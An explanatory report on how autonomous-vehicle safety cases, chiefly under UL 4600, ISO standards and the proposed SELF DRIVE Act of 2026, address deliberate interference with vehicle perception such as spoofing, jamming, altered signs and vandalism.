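# Safety Cases for Autonomous Vehicles and Deliberate Interference with Perception

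## What is a safety case, and how can someone interfere with a vehicle's perception?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for products such as aerospace systems and medical devices. In 2020, the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published UL 4600, a standard for assessing the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision.

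An autonomous vehicle depends on perception, meaning the sensors and software that use camera, lidar, radar and positioning signals to estimate what surrounds it. Perception can fail because of fog, dirt, a broken part or deliberate interference. Deliberate interference is an intentional act that makes perception wrong or unavailable by altering the scene, sending false signals, or blinding or damaging a sensor. A safety case that omits such acts does not cover all of the risk.

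### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is the statement that the developer wants to establish. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a guide from the safety consultancy behind one of the two common notations, adds that a reader must be able to assess the claim as true or false. "Unit testing is complete" meets this condition, but "The vehicle is robust" does not until someone specifies what the vehicle is robust against. The argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to its support, and the evidence is the tests, analyses and records on which that reasoning rests.

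An invented example for a driverless taxi takes four lines:

- Claim: in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the taxi detects a pedestrian at a crossing early enough to stop.
- Argument: detection can fail in a known list of ways, and the developer deals with each in turn.
- Evidence: the track-test report, the road-driving records and the analysis of sensor failures.
- Assumption: nobody has arranged the scene so as to hide the pedestrian.

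A full safety case is a hierarchy of such claims, in which smaller claims support larger ones and the smallest rest on evidence. This structure is hard to follow in prose, so engineers draw it as a diagram. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community body, maintains its definition. In SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, the line of argument is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, a reference to evidence is a "solution" in a circle, and an assumption is an oval with the letter A beside it. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads link a claim to its context and assumptions. Adelard's notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), is simpler. It has three elements, of which the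 argument is optional where the reasoning is obvious, and explanations of scope go into the text of the claim.

The difference matters for the last line of the example. GSN defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, and an assumption attached to a claim applies to the whole argument beneath it. So if the developer attaches "nobody has arranged the scene" to the top claim, every test report below it holds only on that condition, even if the reports don't repeat it. The reader can at least see the assumption in its oval and object to it. In CAE, the same words might be part of a longer claim, where they are easier to miss.

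Neither notation makes an argument good, and SCSC states explicitly that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. But *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022), a NASA paper, says that structuring an argument lets a reader trace each claim to its evidence and makes critical review easier.

### What "acceptably safe" means

In a safety case, a developer argues that the risk remaining after all protective measures, called residual risk, is acceptable, not that nothing can go wrong. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, a paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) adopt the road-vehicle definition of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. They argue that careful development reduces the risk an automated vehicle poses but cannot eliminate it. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who was lead technical contributor to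 UL 4600, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that the rate of losses should be acceptably low, "but it's not going to be zero".

Any such claim holds only in stated conditions. For an automated vehicle, these make up the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. A taxi service might have an ODD of mapped city streets, no snow, and speeds up to 70 km/h. The developer then has to argue that the taxi is safe in those conditions, and need not cover a motorway in a blizzard as long as the taxi stays out of one. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but it suits weather better than deliberate interference, because an operator can check a forecast before sending out the fleet but has no comparable way to predict whether someone at the next junction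 will try to interfere.

### Judging an argument instead of running a test

Many safety standards prescribe a test with a fixed apparatus, procedure and pass mark. For example, a test might place a dummy of a given size at a given distance and require a vehicle approaching at a given speed to stop before hitting it. Anyone can repeat the test and compare the results for different vehicles. But a pass covers only what was in the test. This is a problem in ordinary traffic, and a worse one when someone is hostile, because that person can choose any object and needs only one that the test's designers did not think of.

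UL 4600 belongs to the other family. It standardises the safety case, and Mobility Engineering Technology quotes Koopman as saying, "We're not standardizing the product." UL's *Intent and key principles* confirms that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. The standard also doesn't require any particular technology, such as lidar. Developers may build what they like, but they must follow the standard's rules when they explain why it is safe.

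Given this freedom and no common pass mark, two developers can both satisfy the standard with arguments that are hard to compare, so much depends on who judges them. The approach still seems worthwhile for deliberate interference, because a developer who has to explain why the taxi will detect a pedestrian must either address people who might try to prevent that or record the assumption that no one will.

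### From sensor to driving decision

Cameras record images. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, radar does something similar with radio waves, and a satellite-positioning receiver computes where the vehicle is from the signals of several satellites. None of this yet amounts to a decision. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, describe the usual chain of software that follows:

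1. Perception finds objects in the sensor data and labels them: a car, a cyclist, a red light.
2. Localisation works out the vehicle's own position, in a self-driving car often to within a lane, with the help of a detailed map.
3. Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next, and prediction extends each object's path into the near future.
4. Planning chooses a path and a speed.
5. Control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking.

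Most self-driving cars also combine data from several sensors to produce a list of objects, a step known as sensor fusion. To affect the car, an attacker's false reading therefore has to outweigh the other sensors' readings, last for enough frames, and change the car's plan. Zhang and colleagues stress that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the level of the vehicle. For instance, if someone hides a stop sign from the camera software, a taxi with the sign on its stored map may stop anyway.

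The chain can also make an error worse. In one case from the same research, an attacker feeds a lidar false returns so that the software registers a car that does not exist. A phantom directly in front of the bumper would cause immediate hard braking, but it is difficult to produce against modern sensors. A moving phantom at middle distance is more feasible. Tracking retains it from frame to frame. The prediction module, though working correctly, then turns this modest initial error into an emergency stop by projecting the phantom's path into the vehicle's own, which makes the planner brake for a collision that would never have happened.

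A developer may fairly point out that a laboratory report of a fooled detector does not by itself show that a vehicle is dangerous, but the developer then has to show where in the chain the error stops affecting the vehicle. The research is of limited help because, as Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024) complain in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, studies of attacks usually measure the immediate trick thoroughly but leave its effect on driving unknown. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a modular chain and exclude "end-to-end" designs, in which a single learned model does most of the processing between sensor and steering, so their findings about where errors stop may not apply to those vehicles.

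### Four kinds of deliberate interference

**Altered objects and signs.** An attacker can change the scene so that it misleads a vehicle whose sensors are working properly. For example, a sticker on a traffic sign can lead the camera software to report a different sign or none. Curran and colleagues call such attacks indirect because the attacker changes the environment without tampering with the vehicle or its signals. Their other examples include changes to the road surface that mislead lane detection and patterned clothing that causes a detector to miss or mislabel the wearer.

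**Spoofing** feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. The phantom car in the lidar data is one example, and researchers have produced the same effect in radar. A forged satellite signal can also shift a taxi's estimated position, so that the taxi follows the wrong route or steers for a lane that is not where the software places it. How much the error affects the taxi's driving depends on how heavily the taxi relies on the satellite receiver compared with its other ways of finding its position.

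**Blinding or jamming** a sensor drowns out the real signal instead of imitating it. An attacker might shine a strong light into a camera or swamp a radar with radio noise, so that the sensor misses a pedestrian and much else. The vehicle may diagnose a blinded sensor more easily than a deceived one, whose output can look normal. Crude methods might also work. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police link one man to about 30 eggings of driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. Stumpf does not mention a blocked sensor, but egg across a camera's window would belong in this category.

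**Physical damage.** In July 2026 a man climbed onto a Waymo taxi at a busy junction in East Hollywood, Los Angeles, and began tearing parts from the roof, according to International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*. The windscreen was already shattered. Neither that article nor La Opinión's *Hombre vandaliza taxi autónomo de Waymo en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports a broken sensor, though the man was shouting at one. Both describe the taxi stopped in the junction with traffic backed up around it. Stopping is a reasonable response to an assault on the roof, but it is also a hazard on a fast road, so a developer cannot treat it as a complete answer in the safety case.

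A person can interfere with a vehicle's perception using eggs or bare hands, without knowing anything about perception software. The attacks in the research literature often require considerable knowledge of that software, as well as equipment and patience. A safety case has to address both kinds of interference, and evidence that addresses one may be useless for the other.

### How an object at the roadside can fall between standards

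A driverless taxi is approaching a crossing in daylight, well inside its operational design domain (ODD). Someone has placed an object at the roadside that could cause the taxi's pedestrian detector to miss a person stepping off the kerb. Nobody has touched the taxi, broken into its software or sent it a false signal.

Three international standards divide up most of the neighbouring ground:

- ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which BSI, the British standards body, explains as safety when a system fails: the hazards of faults.
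- ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance falls short, as set out in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).
- ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces, according to SAE International's *ISO/SAE21434 Road Vehicles* (2021).

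No part of the taxi has failed, so ISO 26262 does not obviously apply. The detector's miss closely resembles the performance shortfalls that ISO 21448 addresses, and few engineers would hesitate to treat it as one if the wind had blown the object there. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, so an engineer working to that standard can read an intentional deception as a matter for the security team. The security team works to ISO/SAE 21434, whose scope is built around electronics, and can reply that an object on the pavement is neither electronic nor an attack on anything electronic.

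Both replies are defensible, but other readings are possible. A camera is a component, and one could treat the light entering its lens as an input across an interface. ISO labels the deliberate actions it excludes "feature abuse", which suggests people misusing the vehicle's own functions more than a stranger interfering from the kerb. Neither team deals with the object if each reads its own standard narrowly and nobody checks what the two leave out. The boundary may also change, since ISO lists the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision.

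UL 4600 starts from the whole vehicle. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes it as an umbrella under which the other standards contribute to one system-level result, and the scope text that GlobalSpec reproduces includes "accidental and malicious physical acts". By that wording, the safety case has to address the person who put the object beside the crossing, whatever the other teams decide.

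## What does UL 4600 require about deliberate interference?

The safety case has to address the person who put the object beside the crossing, but no rule in UL 4600 requires the taxi to see past the object. The developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The amount of work this takes depends mainly on the standard's scope text and on a rule about what a developer may leave out.

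### Origin and editions

UL 4600 grew out of a talk on the state of autonomous-vehicle development that Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, gave at a UL event on 26 April 2018. A month earlier, an Uber prototype had struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in what Mobility Engineering Technology calls the first recorded traffic fatality involving an autonomous vehicle. After the talk, Deborah Prince, who managed UL's standards programme, began discussing a possible standard with Wagner. Koopman, who led the technical work, was Edge Case Research's chief technology officer when UL published the standard.

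A panel of 31 experts voted to approve the document after UL received hundreds of comments. Some panelists came from companies developing autonomous vehicles, including Uber, Aurora and Argo AI, and so voted on rules that they would later apply to themselves. Others came from the US Department of Transportation, the insurer Liberty Mutual, universities and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group.

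There have been three editions:

- **1 April 2020.** UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) set out a general framework for autonomous systems, with light road vehicles as the concrete example. Its detailed lists of things to consider were written with cars and small cargo vehicles in mind.
- **15 March 2022.** Among the changes in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) were revised requirements for the safety case itself, for hazards and risks, and for sensors and object tracking.
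- **17 March 2023.** The third edition brought in driverless lorries, as announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL Standards & Engagement is the non-profit organisation that now publishes the standard.

The third edition appears to be the current one. In June 2026 the online shop of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent, and there is no sign of a fourth. Updates have been slower than the standard's contributors expected in 2021, when the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* predicted one every year or two. Researchers have published new attacks on sensors since 2023, but the age of the text is less of a problem because developers have to consider more than what UL listed.

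### Clauses and prompt elements

Each clause of UL 4600 is a requirement followed by a list of prompt elements, which are items that the safety case must consider. UL grades every prompt element as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Koopman describes the result as a long list of "Did you think of that?" questions. The entries include lightning striking a moving vehicle, and black tyre treads on freshly laid black asphalt, which a camera might easily miss. In slides about the standard, Edge Case Research (2020) used the term "seeded hazard lists", which fits because UL supplies the first entries and the developer adds more.

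*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes clause 8.4.1 of UL 4600 as it appeared in the voting draft of December 2019, not in a published edition. The clause concerns the claim that perception performs its function acceptably. The developer must support this claim with at least the false negative rate, which is how often the software misses a real object, and the false positive rate, which is how often it reports an object that does not exist. The developer may add "other relevant metrics". The draft prescribes no particular test for obtaining any of these numbers.

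Deliberate interference can produce both false negatives, such as a pedestrian hidden from the detector, and false positives, such as a phantom car injected into the lidar data. But the measured rates depend on the situations that the developer samples. The taxi's false negative rate on a million ordinary pedestrians may be excellent, but it doesn't measure how well the detector finds a pedestrian standing beside an object designed to defeat it. The clause, at least in its draft form, doesn't specify whether the sample should include such objects, so the developer has to find that obligation elsewhere in the standard.

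The lists are less burdensome than their length suggests. The first edition ran to 281 pages, but Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that people wrongly assume they must act on every line, when "you only have to do the stuff that matters". A developer may skip topics that do not apply to the vehicle, so the safety case for a taxi without lidar need not address forged lidar returns.

UL also says in the scope that the lists are non-exhaustive, and it expects design teams to add whatever else is relevant to their vehicle and its ODD. A developer who learns of a new way to blind the taxi's cameras therefore cannot dismiss it just because no prompt element mentions it. UL also describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, so working through every prompt element does not by itself show that the taxi is safe.

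### What the scope text covers

Paragraph 1.5 of the scope deals directly with security and attacks. It is only two sentences long, and each has to be read closely.

In the opening sentence, UL calls information security "an essential topic" but puts its details out of scope, with two exceptions. One is that the developer must have a Security Plan. The other covers prompt elements about security needs that may arise only when a vehicle drives itself. Because only the details are out of scope, security remains part of the safety case. UL leaves the rules for things like encryption keys and software patches to other standards, which already cover them. Curran and colleagues identify ISO/SAE 21434 as the primary such standard for road vehicles.

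The exception for autonomous operation also makes sense. Any connected car can have its door locks hacked, but only a driverless car relies on its own sensors to tell whether the road ahead is empty. Deceiving those sensors exploits something specific to autonomy, so one would expect UL to add its own prompt elements there.

The other sentence puts "reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse" in scope, along with physical attacks, and gives physical sensor damage as an example. On the most natural reading, "reasonably foreseeable" limits misuse and abuse but not physical attacks. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular misuse, such as a passenger fixing a roof box in front of the lidar. That argument is harder to make when someone has hit the lidar with a hammer. Even if the limit did apply to attacks, the argument would not be persuasive after the attacks on Waymo's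 taxis in Denver and Los Angeles.

Further down, UL (2023) lists the topics that are explicitly in scope. Several of them bear on deliberate interference:

- Operation with sensor data that may be "inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete, or misleading". UL does not limit the causes. The data might mislead because of low sun or because of a person with a laser.
- Human contributions to risk, from pedestrians, other road users, occupants, maintenance staff and even people who aren't on the road. UL includes malicious physical acts here as well as accidental ones.
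- Faulty or biased data used to train and validate machine-learning software, and inexact simulation models. A developer who tests attacks only in simulation therefore also has to argue that the simulation represents them well enough.

The standard calls everything that the safety case covers the "item", which includes any infrastructure, service or support process on which safety depends. If the taxi needs an outside service to correct its satellite position, the developer must also address interference with that service.

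The scope text is clear about some kinds of interference that a taxi might meet, but open to dispute about others.

| Interference | Scope wording that covers it | What a developer could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A man tears a sensor off the roof | Physical attacks, with sensor damage as UL's own example | Nothing |
| Egg covers a camera window | Malicious physical acts; incomplete sensor data | Very little |
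| A sticker changes how a stop sign looks to the camera | Malicious physical acts; misleading sensor data | Whether altering a sign is an attack on the vehicle |
| Laser pulses create a phantom car | Misleading sensor data | Whether this is a detail of information security |
| Radio noise jams the radar | Incomplete sensor data | Whether this is a detail of information security |
| A forged software update changes the detector | Security Plan | How much the safety case itself must contain |

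The laser and the radio noise are the hardest cases. UL puts the effect on the vehicle in scope whatever its cause, so the safety case has to deal with a taxi that brakes for a car that is not there. A developer could argue that sending false signals to a sensor is a matter for information security, that UL has put the details of that subject out of scope, and that this specific exclusion overrides a general phrase about misleading data. The argument has some basis, since many researchers who study these attacks publish in the security literature, but it only allows the developer to leave the detailed engineering of the defence to a security standard, for example how the lidar varies its pulses so that an attacker can't imitate them.

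UL 4600 also limits how much a developer can rely on human help to show that a vehicle is safe. The standard covers operation without human supervision. It includes the vehicle's own response to remote commands, but excludes the safety of remote driving to the extent that it relies on the remote driver. The developer may design the taxi so that a person in a control room takes over in response to jamming, but has to establish outside UL 4600 that the remote driver can drive it safely, perhaps using the same cameras that the attacker has blinded.

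A similar limit applies to people who look after the vehicle. If the developer relies on depot staff to notice and clean off dried egg before a taxi goes out, the safety case must identify that contribution, but the standard has no detailed rules for ensuring that they do this properly.

### What is public about the individual clauses

The scope text establishes that a developer must have a security plan, but does not reproduce the clause or state what the plan must contain. On an older page about the standard's principles, UL also describes security as a requirement whose details are out of scope. A plan can usefully show that the developer has assigned people to the problem and given them a procedure, but it cannot by itself show that the taxi will detect a pedestrian while someone is shining a light into its camera.

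**Sensors and perception.** Sections 8.3 to 8.5 of the voting draft cover sensing, perception and machine learning in detail, as claims that the developer supports with arguments and evidence. The 2022 edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in this part of the standard, so the draft is a good guide to UL's approach but an unreliable source for the current wording.

The same sections of the draft cover machine-learning software, and the current scope adds a concern about inaccurate or biased training data. Neither mentions deliberate corruption of that data. A developer could treat deliberately corrupted data as inaccurate data or assign the problem to the Security Plan. The scope text does not require one over the other.

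**Misuse and vandalism.** The scope text does not include the word "vandalism", but the ordinary meaning of "physical attacks" and "malicious physical acts" covers it. A developer would find it hard to argue, for example, that throwing eggs at a taxi falls outside both terms. The scope text does not specify which acts of misuse or vandalism the prompt elements list.

Readers can see the clauses for free. The voting draft of 13 December 2019 is on the Internet Archive, where UL (2019) has allowed its release for personal use. According to the catalogue entry, most of the draft is identical to the first edition, apart from minor changes. The current text is better for serious use, and UL's online shop lets readers view the standard page by page for free. Koopman has also written a guidebook to the standard. According to its catalogue entry, *UL 4600 Guidebook Sample* (2022) explains the prompt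 elements, summarizes each chapter and tells readers how to find the free view. The sample predates the third edition by a few months.

UL Standards & Engagement has a separate lidar standard, UL 4740, which is a more traditional component-testing standard. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*, it covers durability, exposure to dirt and vehicle fluids, and cybersecurity over the component's life. A developer could cite a UL 4740 result in a UL 4600 safety case as evidence that the lidar keeps working when it gets dirty on the road. The result would be weaker evidence that the lidar keeps working when someone smears something over it on purpose, because that person can choose the substance and apply as much as necessary.

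### Leaving something out of the ODD

UL does not expect a vehicle to provide full service in every situation that the standard covers. In many cases, it expects the developer to deal with a difficult prompt element by excluding it from the ODD. The developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself result in unacceptable risk.

UL gives snow as an example. A developer excludes snow from the ODD, so the vehicles do not start trips when the forecast predicts it. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, though, and snow may begin during a trip. The safety case therefore has to continue:

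1. If snow starts unexpectedly, the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane, despite the snow.
2. Stopping in a lane creates some risk of its own, because another driver may run into the stationary vehicle.
3. Unexpected snow is so rare where the vehicle operates that this added risk is acceptable, and the developer has evidence for the rarity.

In another of UL's examples, the developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings and keeps the vehicle off them with maps and geofencing, a software boundary around the permitted area. But road crews sometimes remove the markings from a paved road while resurfacing it, and traffic continues to use the road. The developer has to argue that the system will quickly identify such roads too.

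In both examples, the developer must still address a condition even after excluding it from the ODD. Edge Case Research's slides likewise include ODD violations among the abnormal conditions that need a response.

The invented safety case for the driverless taxi assumed that nobody had arranged the scene to hide the pedestrian. UL 4600 applies the rule to exclusion from the ODD "or similar approach", which surely covers an assumption that removes hostile people from the argument. The developer may therefore write the assumption down, but the safety case must also explain what happens when it is false and why the resulting risk is acceptable.

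### The same rule applied to a jammed radar

Suppose the taxi's developer excludes from the ODD any radio interference strong enough to blind the radar. As in the snow example, the developer would first try to keep the taxi away from such interference, but there is no forecast for it as there is for snow. If somebody leaves a jammer running at a fixed place, the operator can mark that place on the map and route taxis around it, but only after at least one taxi has encountered the jammer.

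The developer must then argue that the taxi can end its trip safely once jamming starts. The taxi must recognise that its radar has become unreliable, which poorly designed software might fail to do if it mistakes radar noise for a clear path ahead. The cameras and lidar must be good enough to bring the taxi to a stop without the radar, including in fog, when the radar would have been most useful. The taxi must also stop in a tolerable place. Engineers can gather evidence on the first two requirements by jamming a radar on a test track and watching what the vehicle does.

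The comparison with snow fails on rarity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet makes 20 in-lane stops a year because of unexpected snow, and that one such stop in 10,000 leads to an injury. The expected number of injuries is 20 ÷ 10,000, or 0.002 a year, which is one injury in 500 years. Decades of weather records would support the figure of 20.

Now suppose a man with a jammer stops one taxi every evening. At the same rate of one injury per 10,000 stops, the expected number of injuries is 365 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.037 a year, which is one in roughly 27 years. If he also chooses a blind bend, where one stop in 500 leads to an injury, the number rises to 365 ÷ 500, or 0.73 a year. The taxi responds the same way in all cases, but the risk has increased by a factor of 365 because a person chose how often and where it stopped.

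Past records would not have warned the developer about him. A year without jamming may mean that people have no interest in jamming taxis, or that nobody has tried it yet. Unlike snow, jamming could also become more frequent once people learn that it stops traffic. The developer could still defend the exclusion by reducing the harm from each stop, for example by making the taxi pull off the carriageway where it can, and by limiting the number of stops by diverting the fleet after the second one. Alternatively, the developer could bring jamming back into the ODD and argue that the taxi can complete its trip at reduced speed with its other sensors. Either argument is better than claiming that jamming is rare, because it depends on what the developer controls.

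### How strong the duty is

UL 4600 does not specify how bright a light the cameras must withstand or how many attacks out of a hundred the taxi must survive. UL considers what risk society should accept to be a matter of law and policy, outside the standard's scope.

The standard's definitions leave the answer largely to the developer. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk after mitigation, at the level of the whole item, "as defined by the safety case". It bases the definition of "acceptable" on the overall risk determined by the same safety case. The paper concludes that whoever creates the safety case is responsible for defining what "safe" means in it and showing that the vehicle meets that definition.

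Acceptability therefore concerns the total risk more than any single source of it. Prompt element 6.1.1.3.a, which is highly recommended, is to add up the risks for the whole item. A developer who has to produce a sum needs an estimate for deliberate attacks, and trying to find one may expose how little data there is. But if the taxi is much safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, the total could be acceptable even with a considerable risk from attacks. The people who bear that risk might reasonably object, especially if the attacks are concentrated in a few neighbourhoods.

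Following UL 4600 is also voluntary, as UL Standards & Engagement confirms, so the duty binds only developers who claim to conform or have promised someone else that they will.

The duty to consider deliberate interference and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable is a real one. A safety case that omits people who attack sensors conflicts with the standard, however well the developer's taxi would have performed. Another developer might test such attacks, find that its taxi handles some of them badly, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. That developer may still conform if the argument persuades an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the same company.

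## Which other standards and laws call for such an argument?

A developer has to make an argument about the person who put the object beside the crossing only if it has promised to conform to UL 4600. Another standard, ISO/TS 5083, also builds on a safety case, and two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would make a safety case compulsory. All three also address cybersecurity, but that term is a poor fit for physical interference such as a sticker on a stop sign.

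### ISO/TS 5083

ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for automated driving systems. It concentrates on designing the system, verifying that it meets its specification and validating that it is safe in use. UL 4600 is a standard for the later step of assessing a safety case. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) propose that manufacturers use the two together in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, a paper for an SAE congress.

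Mudunuri and colleagues report that ISO/TS 5083 defines the safety case as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments. "Proof" is a stronger word than "argument", but the practical difference is probably small because what must be proved is still acceptable safety, not the absence of risk. The restriction to specific features may matter more. A developer who writes the safety case for one driving feature could more easily leave out interference with an outside service, such as the one that corrects the taxi's satellite position. UL 4600 would count that service as part of the item.

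The paper adds these two standards to the older ones because, it argues, machine-learning software behaves probabilistically, and ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 of SAE's scale of driving automation. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, at Level 4 the system needs no person within its ODD, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere. The paper does not add the standards to address deliberate interference, and fixing the shortcomings it identifies would not automatically prevent attacks like the object at the roadside.

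Mudunuri and colleagues write that ISO/TS 5083 stresses cybersecurity, along with safety by design, layered verification and monitoring after deployment. Their abstract does not mention manipulated sensor input or explain how a security finding enters the argument. A developer could satisfy a general call for cybersecurity by attaching a report on the taxi's software and networks. If the security team never considered lasers aimed at the lidar, the safety case would not cover the phantom car.

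### The safety case in the SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) on 5 February 2026. Two earlier bills of the same name, from 2017 and 2021, never became law. The law firm Sidley analyzed the January discussion draft in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* and judged that the act would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles.

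Under the introduced text, which appears in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a manufacturer could not sell an automated driving system in the United States without first developing a safety case. The case must provide claims, supported by arguments and evidence, for the conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". This is the familiar structure of claim, argument and evidence, now as a condition of sale. The manufacturer would have to include:

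- a description of the hardware and software, including the redundancies and what each sensor can do;
- the ODD, and how the system performs each part of the driving task within it;
- the engineering methods, including each hazard analysis;
- an analysis of safety performance, with the manufacturer's own acceptance criteria;
- how the system anticipates and responds to a potential crash;
- any lights or digital messages that warn nearby road users when the vehicle comes to a stop;
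- how the vehicle meets each item in a list of "competencies", such as detecting pedestrians.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this into a binding standard. Manufacturers would then complete a safety case for each version of the driving system and give it to NHTSA on request. Requiring one for each version is useful against attackers because an update that improves ordinary driving can also make the detector easier to deceive, and the manufacturer would have to address that risk again.

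NHTSA would not have to approve the safety case before the vehicle went on sale. As Sidley explains, manufacturers would certify themselves, as they already do for ordinary cars. The safety-case provisions do not call for an independent assessor either, so outsiders might not read a case that omits deliberate interference until something had gone wrong.

Sidley also identifies a legal difficulty. Federal vehicle standards must be "stated in objective terms", and courts enforce this strictly, but the competencies are defined with words like "appropriately", "likely" and "necessary". A manufacturer and NHTSA could reasonably disagree about whether a safety case establishes the competencies. Hostile people make that judgement harder. When a man is tearing parts off the taxi's roof in the middle of a junction, it isn't obvious whether the appropriate response is to stop or to drive away slowly.

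Under the bill as introduced, a state could not ban the sale of a driverless vehicle if its manufacturer had developed the required safety case. Sidley thinks states might still keep some power over vehicles already in use, such as the power to revoke an operating licence.

### What the cybersecurity plan would cover

The last competency in H.R. 7390 is a description of a cybersecurity plan. The plan must include a written policy for detecting and responding to "cyber attacks, unauthorized intrusions, and false vehicle control commands". It must also include a process for identifying, assessing and mitigating reasonably foreseeable cyber risks to safety, and another for preventing and correcting them, with incident response, intrusion detection and updates as circumstances change.

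This wording plainly covers a criminal who sends the taxi a forged command to accelerate. Someone who fires laser pulses at the lidar neither intrudes into a system nor sends a control command, so the wording would cover the pulses only if NHTSA called them a cyber attack, a term the bill does not define for these provisions. Calling the object beside the crossing a cyber attack would be harder to justify.

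The introduced text also has a numbering mistake here. The manufacturer must explain how the vehicle meets each competency in paragraph (5), but the competencies are in paragraph (4), and paragraph (5) is about a report to Congress. Read literally, the text would not require the safety case to address any competency, including cybersecurity. That can hardly be the intention. The majority staff's memo for the subcommittee, House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026), describes cybersecurity as one of the competencies that the safety case must consider.

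The duty is light because the manufacturer has to describe a plan but not argue that it works. Any safety case that relies on UL 4600's Security Plan alone has the same weakness.

Other parts of the bill provide a stronger basis for covering deceived sensors. One competency is that the system can detect and respond appropriately to any vulnerable road user likely to be present in its ODD. Pedestrians are likely at a crossing, and the bill makes no exception for one whom somebody has made hard to detect. Nor does the overall conclusion about unreasonable risk exclude hostile causes. A manufacturer could answer that the competency concerns ordinary pedestrians in ordinary scenes, and could support it with ordinary test results. But the bill would also let the Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, define, modify or interpret the competencies by regulation. The regulator could therefore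 add deceived and blinded sensors without another law, which seems the most practical way to close the gap.

### The substitute amendment

*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026) would replace the whole bill. It is dated 8 February, two days before the subcommittee met. It keeps the ban on selling without a safety case, the 2027 deadline and, with minor wording changes, the cybersecurity plan. It also inserts a new paragraph (4), which moves the competencies to paragraph (5) and so makes the cross-reference correct.

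The bill would require the manufacturer to argue that the system "meets the need for motor vehicle safety" rather than that it presents no unreasonable risk. The difference is probably smaller than it seems, since the Safety Act that the bill would amend already defines motor vehicle safety in terms of unreasonable risk.

Under the new paragraph, a safety case "may" include, among other things, the manufacturer's safety management system, its procedures for tracking software changes, its use of lessons from incidents, and its monitoring of vehicles in service. The monitoring could include safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements taken after deployment to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. This monitoring is arguably the most valuable part of the amendment for addressing deliberate interference. For example, by counting hard stops for nonexistent objects,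 a manufacturer could notice that somebody was producing phantom cars on one street. But Bilirakis made the monitoring optional, so a manufacturer could leave it out of the safety case and still comply.

Neither version names deceived, blinded or damaged sensors in its safety-case provisions.

### Where H.R. 7390 stands

On 10 February 2026 the subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee. Coyle (2026), in *Review*, a post on a security blog, reports that members offered three amendments and withdrew them all. Coyle does not identify them, but Bill Sponsor's list of actions records the vote and mentions no amendments. The subcommittee therefore appears not to have adopted the substitute, and it probably forwarded the bill as introduced, including its numbering mistake.

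The bill then stalled. On 21 May, the full committee sent 16 bills to the House, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). They included a separate Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, approved by 48 votes to 1, but not H.R. 7390. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. It will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Both versions of the text include the safety case and the cybersecurity plan, but manufacturers have no duty under either version because the bill has not become law.

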